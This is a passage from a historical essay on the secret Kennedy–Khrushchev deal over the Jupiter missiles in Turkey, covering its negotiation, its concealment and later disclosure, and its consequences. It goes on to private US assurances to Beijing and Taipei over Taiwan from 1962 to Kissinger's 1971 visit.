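| Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, 1969 | No deal, but the president had already ordered removal | A short time after the crisis | None |
| Bundy's memoir, 1988 | No bargain, but a firm private assurance | Once the crisis was over | Any Soviet reference would void it |
| Sorensen's statement, 1989 | Explicitly part of the deal | None | Still secret among the Americans who knew |
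| Rusk's memoir, 1990 | Information about missiles that were leaving anyway | None | Not to be a public pledge |

Bundy, Sorensen and Rusk were not at the Justice Department meeting, so they mainly describe the instruction. Sorensen also had Robert Kennedy's diary, which he edited for publication as *Thirteen Days*. At a conference in Moscow, with Dobrynin present, he admitted that the diary was "very explicit" about the deal and that he had cut the passage. Khrushchev, in memoirs published in the West in 1974, stated flatly that Kennedy had promised to remove missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange. He called the pledge symbolic because the missiles were already obsolete.

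Dobrynin's cable is the best evidence of what the two men said to each other. He wrote it within hours, for superiors who would have to act on it the next morning, when a mistake about the American offer could have been disastrous. Robert Kennedy wrote his account for Rusk, who had helped draft the offer, on a day when Kennedy had particular reason to worry about documents. The crossed-out sentence in Robert Kennedy's account supports Dobrynin on the timetable. By then Robert Kennedy had seen the same figure in a letter from Khrushchev, so the two records are not quite independent. But he attributed the figure to Rusk's instructions, and Rusk could have corrected him.

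Dobrynin was not necessarily right about everything, however. The two men's versions of the threat also differ, and each suited its writer. Robert Kennedy recorded saying that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, the Americans would, and that there would then be dead Russians as well as dead Americans. Both men wrote that this was not an ultimatum, but Robert Kennedy called it "a statement of fact" and Dobrynin reported it as a request. They also differ on the pledge not to invade Cuba. Robert Kennedy wrote that it depended on Cuba ending its subversion elsewhere in Latin America, a condition Dobrynin did not report.

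Robert Kennedy's remark about the generals changed a great deal as people repeated it. In the cable, he mentioned in passing that some of them were "itching for a fight". In Khrushchev's memoirs, this became a fear that the army might overthrow the president. Rusk thought Khrushchev had either misunderstood the remark or deliberately misused it. The same people relayed the promise about Turkey, also without an agreed text.

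The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who published the cable in English, find it odd that Robert Kennedy admitted the Soviets would strike back in Europe. A threat to bomb Cuba is less believable if the man delivering it expects terrible retaliation. They conclude that he was asking for help in ending the crisis as well as applying pressure. The conversation included a deadline, a military threat, a concession and an appeal to a shared fear, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate.

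### The Cordier plan

Kennedy also prepared for the possibility that Khrushchev would reject the private offer. The same day, he had Rusk telephone Andrew Cordier, a former senior United Nations official then at Columbia University, and dictate a statement in which Thant would propose removing both the Jupiters and the missiles in Cuba. Cordier was to give it to Thant only after a further signal from Rusk. If the plan had gone ahead, Kennedy could have accepted an open exchange as a United Nations proposal, though the proposal was his own.

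The signal never came, and the plan stayed secret until March 1987, when Bundy read a letter from Rusk at a conference of former officials and scholars in Florida. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, Blanton counts this among the disclosures that revealed Kennedy as a "diplomatic trader" who was looking for a way back from war. Ball, who had been in the room for the secret offer, told reporters that the former Kennedy advisers at the conference, none of whom had known of the plan, were astonished.

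The plan is good evidence that Kennedy wanted a public trade available if the private one failed, and it fits what he said about the trade in the ExComm that day. But it does not show that he would have made the public trade. Rusk told the Los Angeles Times, in *Would Have Made ’62 Swap With Khrushchev, Rusk Says*, that the plan was one of several options and that Kennedy might first have tightened the blockade to gain time. The telephone call to a trusted man in New York did not commit Kennedy to anything. The documents still leave open what he would have done if Khrushchev had not retreated, as the historian Barton Bernstein wrote in *Cuban Missile Crisis* before the plan was disclosed.

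The evidence also rests almost entirely on Rusk's memory. By his account, only he, Kennedy and Cordier knew of the plan, and the other two were dead by the time he wrote. The Los Angeles Times' *JFK Was Ready to Trade, Didn’t Have To* quotes him as writing that the statement "has never seen the light of day". Khrushchev did not know about the plan, so it cannot help explain why he gave way and is relevant only to how far Kennedy would have gone.

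### The public settlement

On Sunday 28 October, Radio Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's agreement to withdraw the missiles in return for the US pledge not to invade Cuba. He did not mention Turkey. To close the matter quickly, the White House released Kennedy's answer at 4:35 p.m., before the official text of Khrushchev's message had arrived, as the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) notes.

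In the published bargain, the Soviet Union would remove the weapons under United Nations supervision. The United States would then end its blockade and, as Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) summarises Kennedy's letter of the 27th, publicly pledge not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev had first asked for more, including an end to US support for other forces that might attack the island, which would have covered the Cuban exiles.

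Inspection was the weak point of the settlement. Rusk had told the ExComm that a United Nations observer corps in Cuba would need at least 300 people from countries with the necessary technical skill, and he expected strong resistance to letting them in. The Joint Chiefs did not trust the broadcast. They warned Kennedy on the 28th that Khrushchev might be playing for time, and recommended bombing the next day unless there was "irrefutable evidence" that the dismantling had begun.

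Thant announced that he would fly to Havana to seek the consent of Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro. Dorn and Pauk report that Kennedy suspended the blockade and the reconnaissance flights during the visit. Castro refused to allow inspectors on Cuban soil, so the Americans had to rely on aerial photographs and on looking at the missiles aboard departing Soviet ships. Since nobody had carried out the inspection that Kennedy's letter required, Washington could treat its pledge as conditional. A later administration had to piece together even the public half of the settlement. In a White House memo published by the Office of the Historian, an official answered a request for the "precise language" of the understandings on Cuba by copying out extracts from the 1962 letters.

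### The letter that went back

Khrushchev also wanted the secret part of the deal in writing. His private *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), sent on 28 October, set out what Dobrynin had reported: the difficulty with NATO, the four to five months needed to remove the missiles, and the wish to continue the discussion confidentially through Robert Kennedy and the ambassador. Khrushchev explained that he had left Turkey out of his broadcast to respect the president's wishes. He also wrote that all the proposals in his public message took into account Kennedy's agreement to resolve the matter of the Turkish bases, which was the link the Americans least wanted on paper.

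Dobrynin delivered the letter, unsigned, at 7:45 on Monday evening. Robert Kennedy read it twice and said nothing. He studied it overnight, consulted Rusk and Thompson, and called Dobrynin back at 2:15 on Tuesday afternoon to return it. The meeting lasted about fifteen minutes, and the two men again gave different accounts of what was said.

In the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Robert Kennedy wrote that he told Dobrynin the letter was misleading and there could never be a deal over the Turkish bases, and that Dobrynin said he understood. Robert Kennedy warned that if the president had to reply, Moscow would not like the answer. When Dobrynin promised that his government would never publish the correspondence, he reminded Dobrynin that it had also promised never to put missiles in Cuba. Yet in the same memo, Robert Kennedy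 wrote that he expected to work out a satisfactory resolution with the NATO allies within four or five months.

In the *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Dobrynin reports that Robert Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" on the president's behalf and promised action within the period already mentioned. Kennedy objected only to putting the understanding in letters, because of the risk to his career. Dobrynin asked again whether the president really confirmed it, and Kennedy again said yes.

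Robert Kennedy also gave Dobrynin reasons to rely on a spoken promise. He gave his word, and said that Rusk and Thompson knew of the understanding and would confirm it. He also pointed out that earlier that year, after a private appeal in Khrushchev's name, the president had promised orally to withdraw American soldiers from Thailand and had done so. This precedent was probably the best of the three assurances, because Moscow had already seen the president keep the same kind of promise, made through the same channel.

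Dobrynin took the letter back without waiting for instructions. He told Moscow that refusing would only weaken the firm statements he had just heard. That was sensible, but he had given up the only written proof and needed to show that he had got something for it, so he had a reason to make those statements sound as firm as possible.

In both Dobrynin's report and his own, Robert Kennedy repeats the timetable, refuses to put anything in writing and names Rusk and Thompson as people who knew. The reports disagree about whether the Jupiters' removal was in exchange for the Soviet withdrawal. Washington could call the removal a plan it had merely mentioned, while Moscow could call it an obligation. Only Dobrynin's version describes an agreement by Lipson's test of reciprocal promises. His version is more believable because Robert Kennedy wrote explicitly in his diary that Turkey was part of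 the deal. But if the Jupiters had stayed, Khrushchev would have had no American document to prove the promise.

### Getting the missiles out of Turkey

The president could not simply order the Jupiters home, because Turkey and Italy had signed agreements to accept them and valued them as a sign that the United States would defend them. The removal covered 45 missiles, 15 in Turkey and 30 in Italy. Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin had never discussed the Italian missiles, but according to the National Security Archive (2023), these had to be removed too, to help conceal the deal over Turkey.

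Most of the people who worked on removing the Jupiter missiles did not know why they were doing it. McNamara put the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, in charge and told him not to ask the reason. Air Force leaders received orders to dismantle the missiles but knew nothing of the promise. Several State Department officials argued against the removal or wanted to delay it. Burr and Nuti found in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Rusk signed a November memo making this case to the president. Refusing to sign might have made his staff wonder why.

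McNamara raised the replacement of the Jupiter missiles with the Italian and Turkish defence ministers at a NATO meeting in Paris in mid-December, and the move was explained as modernisation. The Jupiters were obsolete and invited attack, while submarines carrying Polaris missiles could patrol the Mediterranean and would be much harder to find. Most of this was true, which made it a good cover story. Officials planning the diplomacy in January agreed to speak of "replacing" the missiles and to avoid the word "withdrawal". One of them, Seymour Weiss, who did not know about the deal, was determined to keep any date out of the talks because a deadline would make people suspect one. The date of 1 April got out anyway, as the day by which the first submarine would be on station, and Italian leaders took it as an important clue to a deal. Their prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked Kennedy and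 McNamara directly whether they had made a trade with Moscow, and both denied it.

Italy agreed to the removal of its missiles within weeks. Turkey took until spring and received more in return. Its defence minister, İlhami Sancar, told McNamara that the removal would leave his country feeling alone. The Turks asked to put their own sailors on the Polaris submarines, but Washington refused. Instead it offered early delivery of F-104 fighter-bombers, which meant diverting aircraft already assigned to Taiwan, Denmark, Norway and Greece. When the Turkish generals still hesitated, the State Department reversed a planned cut in military aid, raising the ceiling from $120 million to $150 million, and sent General Robert Wood to reassure them. Throughout these months of bargaining, Turkey did not know that Robert Kennedy had already promised the removal.

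NATO as a whole learned late about the removal of the missiles. In January the American ambassador to NATO complained that most members of its council had read about it in the press. Washington then drafted a memorandum, to be presented to the council jointly with Italy and Turkey, that described the change as a military improvement.

The Air Force called the dismantling Operation Pot Pie. It began in Italy on 1 April 1963 and in Turkey on 15 April. On 25 April McNamara told the president in a handwritten note that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday", nearly six months after the meeting at the Justice Department. By Dobrynin's account, Robert Kennedy had said the removal would take at least four or five months, so Moscow had little reason to call the timing a breach.

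Khrushchev's public proposal had included inspectors on Turkish soil, but the secret promise did not. Soviet officials could still follow much of the removal, which the public saw as the replacement of an old weapon. In January the Turkish foreign minister told the newspaper *Milliyet* that the bases would be dismantled. The State Department instructed its embassies not to help photographers at the launch sites, for fear of comparisons with Cuba, but also not to stop anyone from photographing the missiles on trucks, because too much concealment would look mysterious. Soviet officials could not inspect the warheads, which left by air, and they had to wait through the winter before there was anything to see.

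Removing the Jupiters did little to reduce the danger to the Soviet Union. American commanders reassigned the missiles' targets to other weapons, and the Joint Chiefs expected no loss in the ability to hit those targets. The day before the dismantling began in Turkey, the Polaris submarine *Sam Houston* arrived at İzmir. Washington had arranged the visit to reassure the Turks, and one local headline read "Submarine which scares Soviets is in Izmir".

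## Whether secrecy helped over Cuba, and what it cost

Arguments about the Jupiter promise often merge two questions: whether Kennedy's offer to remove the missiles from Turkey helped end the crisis, and whether he had to make it in secret. The offer may have mattered a great deal even if he could safely have made it in public. He may also have been prudent to keep it secret, whether or not Khrushchev would have withdrawn without it.

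### What Khrushchev had decided before he heard the offer

The best Soviet evidence is a set of terse notes on the meetings of the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee. On 27 October, hours before Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin, Khrushchev told the Presidium that he did not expect the Americans to attack but could not rule it out. "I think that we should not be obstinate," he said, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 62* (1962). If Moscow got the American bases in Turkey and Pakistan removed in return, "then we will end up victorious". In his letter that day, he asked only about Turkey. So he was already willing to withdraw in exchange for concessions, and he thought he could count the exchange as a victory. The notes do not record whether he would have accepted less.

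By the next day, Khrushchev was apparently willing to remove the missiles even before he heard Dobrynin's report on Robert Kennedy. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), he first gives an order to strike back if the Americans attack, then says, "We agree to dismantle the missile installations," and dictates his letter to Kennedy. Dobrynin's report appears only further down, in a continuation of the session whose attendance list omits the foreign and defence ministers.

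The decision and the letter both come before Dobrynin's report in the notes, which would be odd if the report had caused the decision. The order doesn't settle the matter, though. The notes give no clock times, and the numbered items run I, V, II, III, IX, so the note-taker was not simply working down an agenda. Some members may also have known what was in the cable before anyone formally raised it.

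If the Presidium notes are in the right order, Khrushchev was already accepting when Dobrynin's message reached him. The usual account puts the message first. In Reuters' *Cuban Missile Crisis Proved Compromise Is Key* (2012), the political scientist Graham Allison describes a public deal, a private ultimatum and a "secret sweetener", and says Khrushchev accepted after Dobrynin got word to him.

Fear of an attack is the obvious alternative explanation. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak party leader, Antonín Novotný, on 30 October that "this time we really were on the verge of war" and that the Kremlin had had to act very quickly. But he was also defending himself, because he knew that the Chinese and the Cubans thought he had surrendered, and his decision looked better if the danger had been greater.

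### Selling restraint

Kennedy had publicly warned Moscow in September against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev had put them there, and Kennedy had not attacked. Many people believe that a government loses credibility when it doesn't punish someone for crossing a red line, so it may seem strange that an American threat could still work.

A study of eleven red lines in the crisis qualifies this belief. It argues that a government that has just crossed a line fears retaliation only briefly, during what the study calls a window of credibility. If the other government moves quickly, it can demand concessions in exchange for forgoing retaliation that might start a war. The study also finds that governments often did best by making their demands clear while staying vague about what would happen if the other side refused.

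On this view, Kennedy's offer not to bomb was valuable to Khrushchev before anyone mentioned Turkey. It would have lost value if Kennedy had waited until the missiles were operational and Moscow had stopped expecting an attack. In the study's account, American brinkmanship and the Jupiter concession both contributed to the withdrawal, so this offer does not explain the whole outcome. The finding may not carry over to disputes where retaliation is less frightening, because all eleven red lines come from a single nuclear crisis in which both leaders had unusually strong reasons to hold back.

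### How the promise could still have helped

Even after deciding to withdraw, Khrushchev could have repeated his public demand about Turkey or haggled for a few more days while the American military prepared to strike. Dobrynin's report gave him a reason not to. It also gave him something to tell colleagues who doubted him, as Sorensen said Kennedy intended.

Khrushchev certainly valued the promise, since he tried to get it in writing the same day. His letter tied it to the Soviet withdrawal, but that does not prove the promise caused the withdrawal. Khrushchev had good reason to claim a link whether or not there was one, because it turned Kennedy's voluntary favour into an obligation.

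The promise to withdraw the Jupiters from Turkey may have mattered again in November. Rusk later told senators that Washington had not made a sharp issue of the Soviet bombers in Cuba until the missiles were well offshore. Washington then pressed hard, and Moscow removed 42 bombers as well. Moscow was still waiting for the Jupiters to leave, and a quarrel over the bombers could have put that at risk. But this is a guess about Soviet motives, and fear of a renewed crisis would also explain the removal.

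The Jupiter promise probably helped Khrushchev withdraw quickly and without further bargaining, but it probably wasn't the reason he withdrew. Kennedy could not have known that on Saturday evening. He faced a public Soviet demand and the prospect of ordering an air strike, so the offer was sensible even if it turned out to be more than Khrushchev needed.

### Whether the offer had to be secret

Kennedy's fears about the alliance had some basis. That Saturday he asked how talks with the Turks were going. Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official, replied that, according to the American ambassador, withdrawal was "absolutely anathema" to them (transcript, *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*).

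The ambassador, Raymond Hare, was less categorical in his own telegram. Burr and Nuti report that he thought a good case could be made for removing the Jupiters in exchange for the Soviet missiles, if Washington could find the proper means. He feared that the Turks would see their interests "being traded off in order to appease an enemy". His counterpart in Rome expected the Italian reaction to be manageable. Hare's advice is a fairly strong argument for secrecy, because it suggests that the Turks would mind a visible trade much more than losing the missiles.

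Kennedy also had domestic political reasons to keep the deal secret. Congressional elections were ten days away, and a public deal would have let critics accuse him of giving in to blackmail.

Yet Kennedy seems to have been ready to accept the political damage of an open trade. Kornbluh (2022), in *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson*, quotes him on tape imagining 500 air sorties and perhaps an invasion, "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey". He told his advisers that the allies would lose their courage once the fighting began, and that everybody would then call the trade a pretty good proposition. The statement he had Rusk dictate to Cordier also suggests this. If Kennedy would have conceded openly rather than fight, he needed secrecy to avoid the political damage, not to avoid a war.

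The better argument for secrecy is that it saved time. An open trade would have needed at least a show of consultation with NATO and with Turkey, which had just rejected the idea. Most of the ExComm would have argued against it. In secret, Kennedy could send his brother to meet the Soviet ambassador within the hour. The hours saved mattered because the Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb Cuba within two days.

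Nobody can test the prediction that an open trade would have broken up NATO, but Italy's reaction is some evidence that the alliance could have survived one. In January 1963 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome and told the American embassy that "almost everyone" he met suspected a deal with the Russians. President Antonio Segni said that he had risked his political life to host the Jupiter missiles, and thought they had been part of the bargain. Italy agreed to give them up anyway. But Italian leaders only suspected a trade, and Washington's denials let them accept the removal without admitting that anyone had bargained without consulting them.

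The case for secrecy was much weaker by the summer of 1963, after the missiles had left both Cuba and Turkey, than it had been on 27 October 1962. But the people who knew about the deal kept it secret for another quarter of a century.

### The denials

Kennedy began hiding the secret deal on Turkey on the day of the settlement, when he telephoned the three living former presidents. His own recording system captured the calls. According to the National Security Archive, he told Dwight Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal" and told Harry Truman that he had rejected the Soviet demand about Turkey. He told Herbert Hoover that the Soviets had gone back to their more reasonable position.

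Not everyone inside the government believed the story. By 30 October some officials in the State Department's European bureau were sure that Kennedy had approved a trade. Seymour Weiss was equally sure that he had not, and asked a colleague to find out. When Kissinger's report from Rome reached Washington, Rusk sent word to the embassies in Europe that Kissinger had no official role and that "we want to discourage him". Burr and Nuti suspect Rusk was annoyed because the rumour appeared in a telegram that other officials and code clerks would read.

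A week later Rusk briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in closed session. The transcript, *Briefing on Cuban Developments* (1963), shows how close the senators came to uncovering the deal. George Aiken pointed out that the public would connect the removal of the Jupiters, announced the day before, with Khrushchev's demand in October. Rusk replied that he had first discussed removing them with the Turkish foreign minister in April 1961 and that the president had rejected the Soviet message on the day it came. Aiken then asked why, if the missiles were leaving anyway, the United States had not got something from Khrushchev in return. Rusk said it would be very hard to trade that kind of modernization for a quid pro quo.

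Finally, Bourke Hickenlooper asked Rusk to confirm that the removal was "in no way shape or form directly or indirectly connected" with the settlement or the discussions over Cuba. "That is correct, sir," Rusk said.

Bundy later wrote that what he and his colleagues said was usually true "in the narrowest sense". Rusk's answer was not true even in that sense, because he had himself proposed the message about Turkey that Robert Kennedy took to Dobrynin. Senator Stuart Symington said he was glad to hear there was no relationship, but John Stennis, who was also in the room, remained convinced that there had been a trade.

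The same session offers some support for the administration's fear of telling Congress. Senator Frank Lausche complained that after the senators' last closed meeting with Rusk, a newspaper columnist had printed paragraphs of supposed quotations from it, some of them wrong.

### The attack on Adlai Stevenson

Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had urged Kennedy from the start to negotiate. On 17 October he wrote that "the existence of nuclear missile bases anywhere is negotiable" and that Kennedy should make this clear before taking any action. Three days later he proposed giving up the American naval base at Guantánamo, Cuba, in exchange for the removal of the Soviet installations. He would have left the missiles in Turkey and Italy for later talks. Kennedy rejected most of this plan but left open the possibility of a missile trade.

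In December the *Saturday Evening Post* published an inside account of the crisis by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, a close friend of the president. It quoted Rusk as saying "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." An unnamed official said that "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that gave part of Czechoslovakia to Hitler, and that Stevenson had wanted to trade American bases for Cuban ones. Kennedy had by then traded American missiles for the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and McNamara had also recommended considering such a trade.

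Kennedy wrote to Stevenson that he regretted the fuss and had not talked to any newspapermen about the crisis. This was untrue. Bartlett said in an oral history that he had shown Kennedy the section on Stevenson before publication. Accounts differ on how much further Kennedy went. According to Kornbluh's summary of Alsop's memoirs, the president deleted a paragraph favourable to Stevenson and left the Munich line in place. The historian Gregg Herken, drawing on Alsop's letters and interviews with his family, concluded that Kennedy had pencilled in the Munich line himself. Nobody can check the page, because Alsop sent it to Kennedy as a Christmas present and wrote that it had "long since been reduced to ashes".

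Stevenson told George Ball at the State Department that a lunch at the United Nations had been "shattering" and that the article had done incalculable damage. Ball, one of the nine who knew about the promise, pressed Kennedy to defend Stevenson but could not tell Stevenson that the president had taken his advice.

Kennedy's part in the article is well documented, but his motive is less clear. Kornbluh argues that he sacrificed Stevenson to distance the White House from the trade, and the article certainly had that effect. But Bartlett thought Kennedy considered the article accurate, and a president who found an adviser too soft might have let the line stand even if he had no secret to protect. Either way, the secrecy made the attack on Stevenson safer, because nobody who knew about the trade was free to reveal it.

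### How the secret came out

Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his assassination, first disclosed that he and Dobrynin had discussed the Jupiters, but the text, as edited by Sorensen, denied that they had made a deal. Because the book gave such a frank account of the meeting, readers had little reason to suspect that it left out the deal itself.

In 1974, Khrushchev's memoirs contradicted the American claim that there had been no deal over the missiles in Turkey. Many scholars came to believe him, but the surviving American officials held to their version. There was no American document to refute them, because Robert Kennedy had handed back the Soviet letter about the deal more than a decade earlier.

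Between 1987 and 1989, new evidence contradicted the American version. The Kennedy Library began to release transcripts of the White House tapes, and Bundy described the private assurance in his memoir. In January 1989, after prodding from Dobrynin, Sorensen admitted that he had cut the deal from *Thirteen Days* because it was still secret. Dobrynin's cable appeared in English in 1994. Blanton blames the slow recovery of the record on classification, bureaucratic inertia and the self-interest of participants who wanted to "massage the record".

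Some of the secrecy no longer serves any purpose. According to the National Security Archive (2014), the Pentagon still refused to acknowledge the Jupiter deployments more than fifty years later. Burr and Nuti found that officials had removed many documents from the State Department's archival files around 2001 and reclassified them. Yet Italy's air force has published a history of its Jupiter unit with photographs and operating diagrams.

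### The lesson about firmness

Critics of the cover-up say it taught Americans the wrong lesson. Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship* describes a myth that toughness wins and that nuclear superiority decides crises, and blames that myth for "untold consequences" in Vietnam and the arms race. Kornbluh says only that the false history arguably contributed to a reliance on force.

The standard American account of the crisis has influenced scholarship. Two major datasets of international crises code Cuba as an American victory, according to Duck of Minerva's *On the Legitimating Effects of Brinksmanship* (2022), and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig relies on that account to argue that nuclear superiority gives an advantage. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) finds that advocates of nuclear superiority still invoke the crisis. The coding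 is defensible, since the Soviets gave up new missiles and the Americans gave up obsolete ones. But a researcher who uses it to measure what threats achieve will credit threats with results that a concession helped to produce.

The link to Vietnam is weaker. In 1964 Lyndon Johnson said that it had taken "great American firmness and good sense" to turn Khrushchev back over Berlin and Cuba. Johnson had not been told about the trade, so he may well have believed this. But his remark doesn't show that he would have chosen differently in Vietnam had he known. McNamara, Bundy and Rusk all knew about the trade and supported sending American forces to fight there, while Ball knew and opposed it, so knowing evidently did not settle anyone's view of the war.

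The claim is weaker still for Iraq. In 2002 George W. Bush quoted Kennedy's televised speech of October 1962 to argue that a country need not wait for weapons to be fired before it acts. The deal had been public for thirteen years by then, and Kennedy would have given the same speech if he had later made the trade openly. Benjamin Netanyahu praised Kennedy's red line at the United Nations in 2012, when the truth was even easier to find. The first version of a story may stick, but leaders also pick the history that suits them, so the secrecy of 1962 cannot fully explain why Bush and Netanyahu cited Kennedy as they did.

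### What Khrushchev and Castro lost

Khrushchev could not publicly claim the one gain he had said would make him the winner. Dobrynin reported on 30 October that Robert Kennedy had insisted the missiles would leave Turkey "without any mention that this is connected to the Cuban events". The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962) records that on the same day Khrushchev asked Novotný, a loyal ally, "Who won?" and defended the withdrawal to him.

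The men who removed Khrushchev in October 1964 knew about the gain that secrecy had hidden from the Soviet public, the Chinese and the Cubans. The Presidium had discussed Dobrynin's report, and Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev as party leader, appears on the attendance list for that part of the session. That makes it harder to blame secrecy for Khrushchev's fall, although the gain might have counted for more with his colleagues if they could all have boasted about it.

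Castro's grievance is well documented, but the secret promise was only part of it. Moscow had excluded him from the whole negotiation, including the part that was broadcast on the radio. The Soviet leader Anastas Mikoyan spent 3 to 12 November in Havana trying to repair relations, and Zubok's *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union* calls the talks dramatic. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962) records him explaining to Castro and his colleagues on 4 November why Moscow had left them out. Publishing the trade would not have spared Castro this exclusion, and might have added the insult of seeing Cuba publicly exchanged for Turkey.

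Excluding Castro also had practical consequences. On 27 October Khrushchev told the Presidium that Moscow would agree to verification, which meant inspectors on Cuban soil. The Presidium didn't plan a letter asking Castro to let in the Red Cross until the next day, after Khrushchev had dictated his acceptance to Kennedy. Castro's refusal soured relations between Moscow and Havana for years.

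## Private American assurances over Taiwan, from 1962 to today

Four months before the Cuban bargain, the Kennedy administration privately assured Beijing that it would not help anyone invade China. In this case it left out its ally, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government, which had retreated to Taiwan after losing the Chinese civil war in 1949 and still claimed to rule all of China. Washington recognised that claim and had promised by treaty to defend Taiwan. Later presidents gave private assurances to both Beijing and Taipei, and officials were still arguing about one of them in 2026.

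### The alarm of June 1962

The United States and the People's Republic had no embassies in each other's capitals, so their ambassadors met in third countries. The meetings began in Geneva in August 1955 and later moved to Warsaw, according to *Sino-U.S. Ambassadorial Talks* by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In *The Road to Beijing*, Schell (2021) counts 134 meetings up to 1971. Kissinger, quoted there, called them "sterile", but the meeting of 23 June 1962 was an exception.

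Chiang believed the famine on the mainland had given him a chance to return. In February he proposed dropping five teams of 200 soldiers south of the Yangtze to start uprisings, and told a visiting Pentagon official that he wanted only American "tacit agreement" and perhaps some secret logistical help. Everett Drumright, the American ambassador in Taipei, advised Washington in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Republic of China* not to answer with "a flat negative", because Chiang might then go ahead alone. Rusk thought the plan was nonsense, but the White House decided to stall. It told Taipei it would prepare aircraft for one team, keep the aircraft on American soil, and hand them over only if both governments agreed an operation was feasible.

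To Beijing, this could look like preparation for war. Senior Americans kept visiting Taipei, and Kennedy had chosen Alan Kirk, an admiral who had commanded ships at the Normandy landings, as his next ambassador there. By 20 June American intelligence had detected seven Chinese divisions moving into Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, with perhaps five more on the way. Most officials in Washington thought the move was defensive, though the CIA warned of an attack on the small Nationalist-held islands just off the coast.

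Kennedy decided to both reassure and warn Beijing. On 22 June Averell Harriman, the State Department's senior official for East Asia, invited Dobrynin to his house for a drink. According to Harriman's record, he told Dobrynin that Washington had no intention "under existing circumstances" of encouraging or supporting an attack on the mainland, and that Chiang had agreed not to take offensive action without American consent. When Dobrynin seemed surprised that the United States might defend the offshore islands, Harriman answered, "why not?" The next day in Warsaw, the American ambassador, John Moors Cabot, gave the same assurance to his Chinese counterpart, Wang Bingnan.

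On 27 June, Kennedy publicly opposed the use of force in the Taiwan Strait and repeated that the United States would defend Taiwan, according to the transcript published by the American Presidency Project. He said the United States would judge an attack on the offshore islands, Quemoy and Matsu, by what it meant for Taiwan's safety. When a reporter asked about a Nationalist return to the mainland, Kennedy said only that American arrangements in the area were defensive. He told another reporter that Chiang's 1954 promise to seek American agreement first "still governs".

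Anyone could infer from the public statements that Chiang needed US permission to attack, but Beijing and Moscow learned only from the private messages that Kennedy did not intend to give it. At the press conference, Kennedy added a threat. He also made both the threat and the restraint public, where Congress and Chiang could hear them, so dropping either would have hurt him politically. The phrase "under existing circumstances" left him some room to change his position. In May he had privately told intelligence officials that he would not rule out backing Chiang if conditions on the mainland got much worse, though he may have been humouring them.

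Chinese evidence suggests the private message mattered. Foreign Minister Chen Yi let British diplomats know that Beijing appreciated the assurance that Chiang would get neither support nor encouragement, which is closer to what Cabot said than to anything Kennedy said in public. Wang wrote in his 1985 memoir that what he learned at the meeting carried considerable weight in decisions at home. He also remembered Cabot suggesting that the two governments could jointly restrain Chiang, which goes well beyond the assurance in the American record. But if the Chinese build-up was defensive, Beijing had no attack to call off, and the assurance could at most make an accidental war less likely. Beijing promised nothing in return, so by Lipson's test this was an assurance rather than an agreement.

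### What Washington told Chiang

Reports of the Warsaw assurance soon reached the press. Chiang asked Kirk to confirm that they were false, and Kirk replied that the United States had only repeated its call for both sides to renounce force. Washington ignored Chiang's later requests for a public clarification. The leak probably did some good by showing Taipei how little support it had. The Nationalists toned down their talk of a counterattack, and by mid-1963 their planners had turned from large landings to small raids.

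Washington still did not want to refuse Chiang outright. In August 1962 the State Department let Kirk decide whether to encourage the Nationalists to study an amphibious assault in support of a widespread uprising. It assumed that his purpose would be "educational" and that he would avoid any appearance of joint planning. Harriman also saw raids by teams of about twenty men as a way to divert pressure for a larger operation. The Nationalists began sending teams in October, and Chinese forces destroyed all of them.

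These raids exposed a gap in the assurance. Cabot had said that Washington would not support an attack on the mainland, but apparently the two sides had not settled whether a raid by twenty men counted as an attack. In August 1963 Wang complained that China had wiped out six commando groups in June alone. Cabot's report, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), quotes Wang as saying that American "performance hardly supports the assurances given". Lipson would take such a complaint as a sign that Beijing believed it had an understanding. Wang may not have been very alarmed, though. After the meeting he stopped Cabot to ask whether he had had a holiday. According to a CIA report that spring, a Chinese foreign ministry official had said that the raids did not worry Beijing because of what the two sides had understood at Warsaw.

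Beijing could easily check the larger promise. Chiang lacked the ships and aircraft he needed to cross the Strait in force, and China would have seen the Americans supplying them.

### Kissinger and Nixon in Beijing

The Warsaw talks also opened the way to Nixon's visit. Kissinger reported in *Memorandum Kissenger to Nixon on Warsaw Talks* that, at a session in early 1970, the Chinese offered to receive a presidential envoy in Beijing. They made clear that Taiwan was the fundamental question and that other issues could be resolved once it was settled.

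Kissinger flew to Beijing in secret in July 1971. According to the American transcript, he told Premier Zhou Enlai on the first day that Washington was not seeking "two Chinas" or "one China, one Taiwan", and that he expected Taiwan's political future to develop in the direction Zhou wanted. About two-thirds of the American forces on the island were there because of the Vietnam War, and Kissinger said they would leave soon after it ended. He wrote in his memoirs that Taiwan came up only briefly in that first session, but it takes up about a fifth of the transcript, which became public in 2002.

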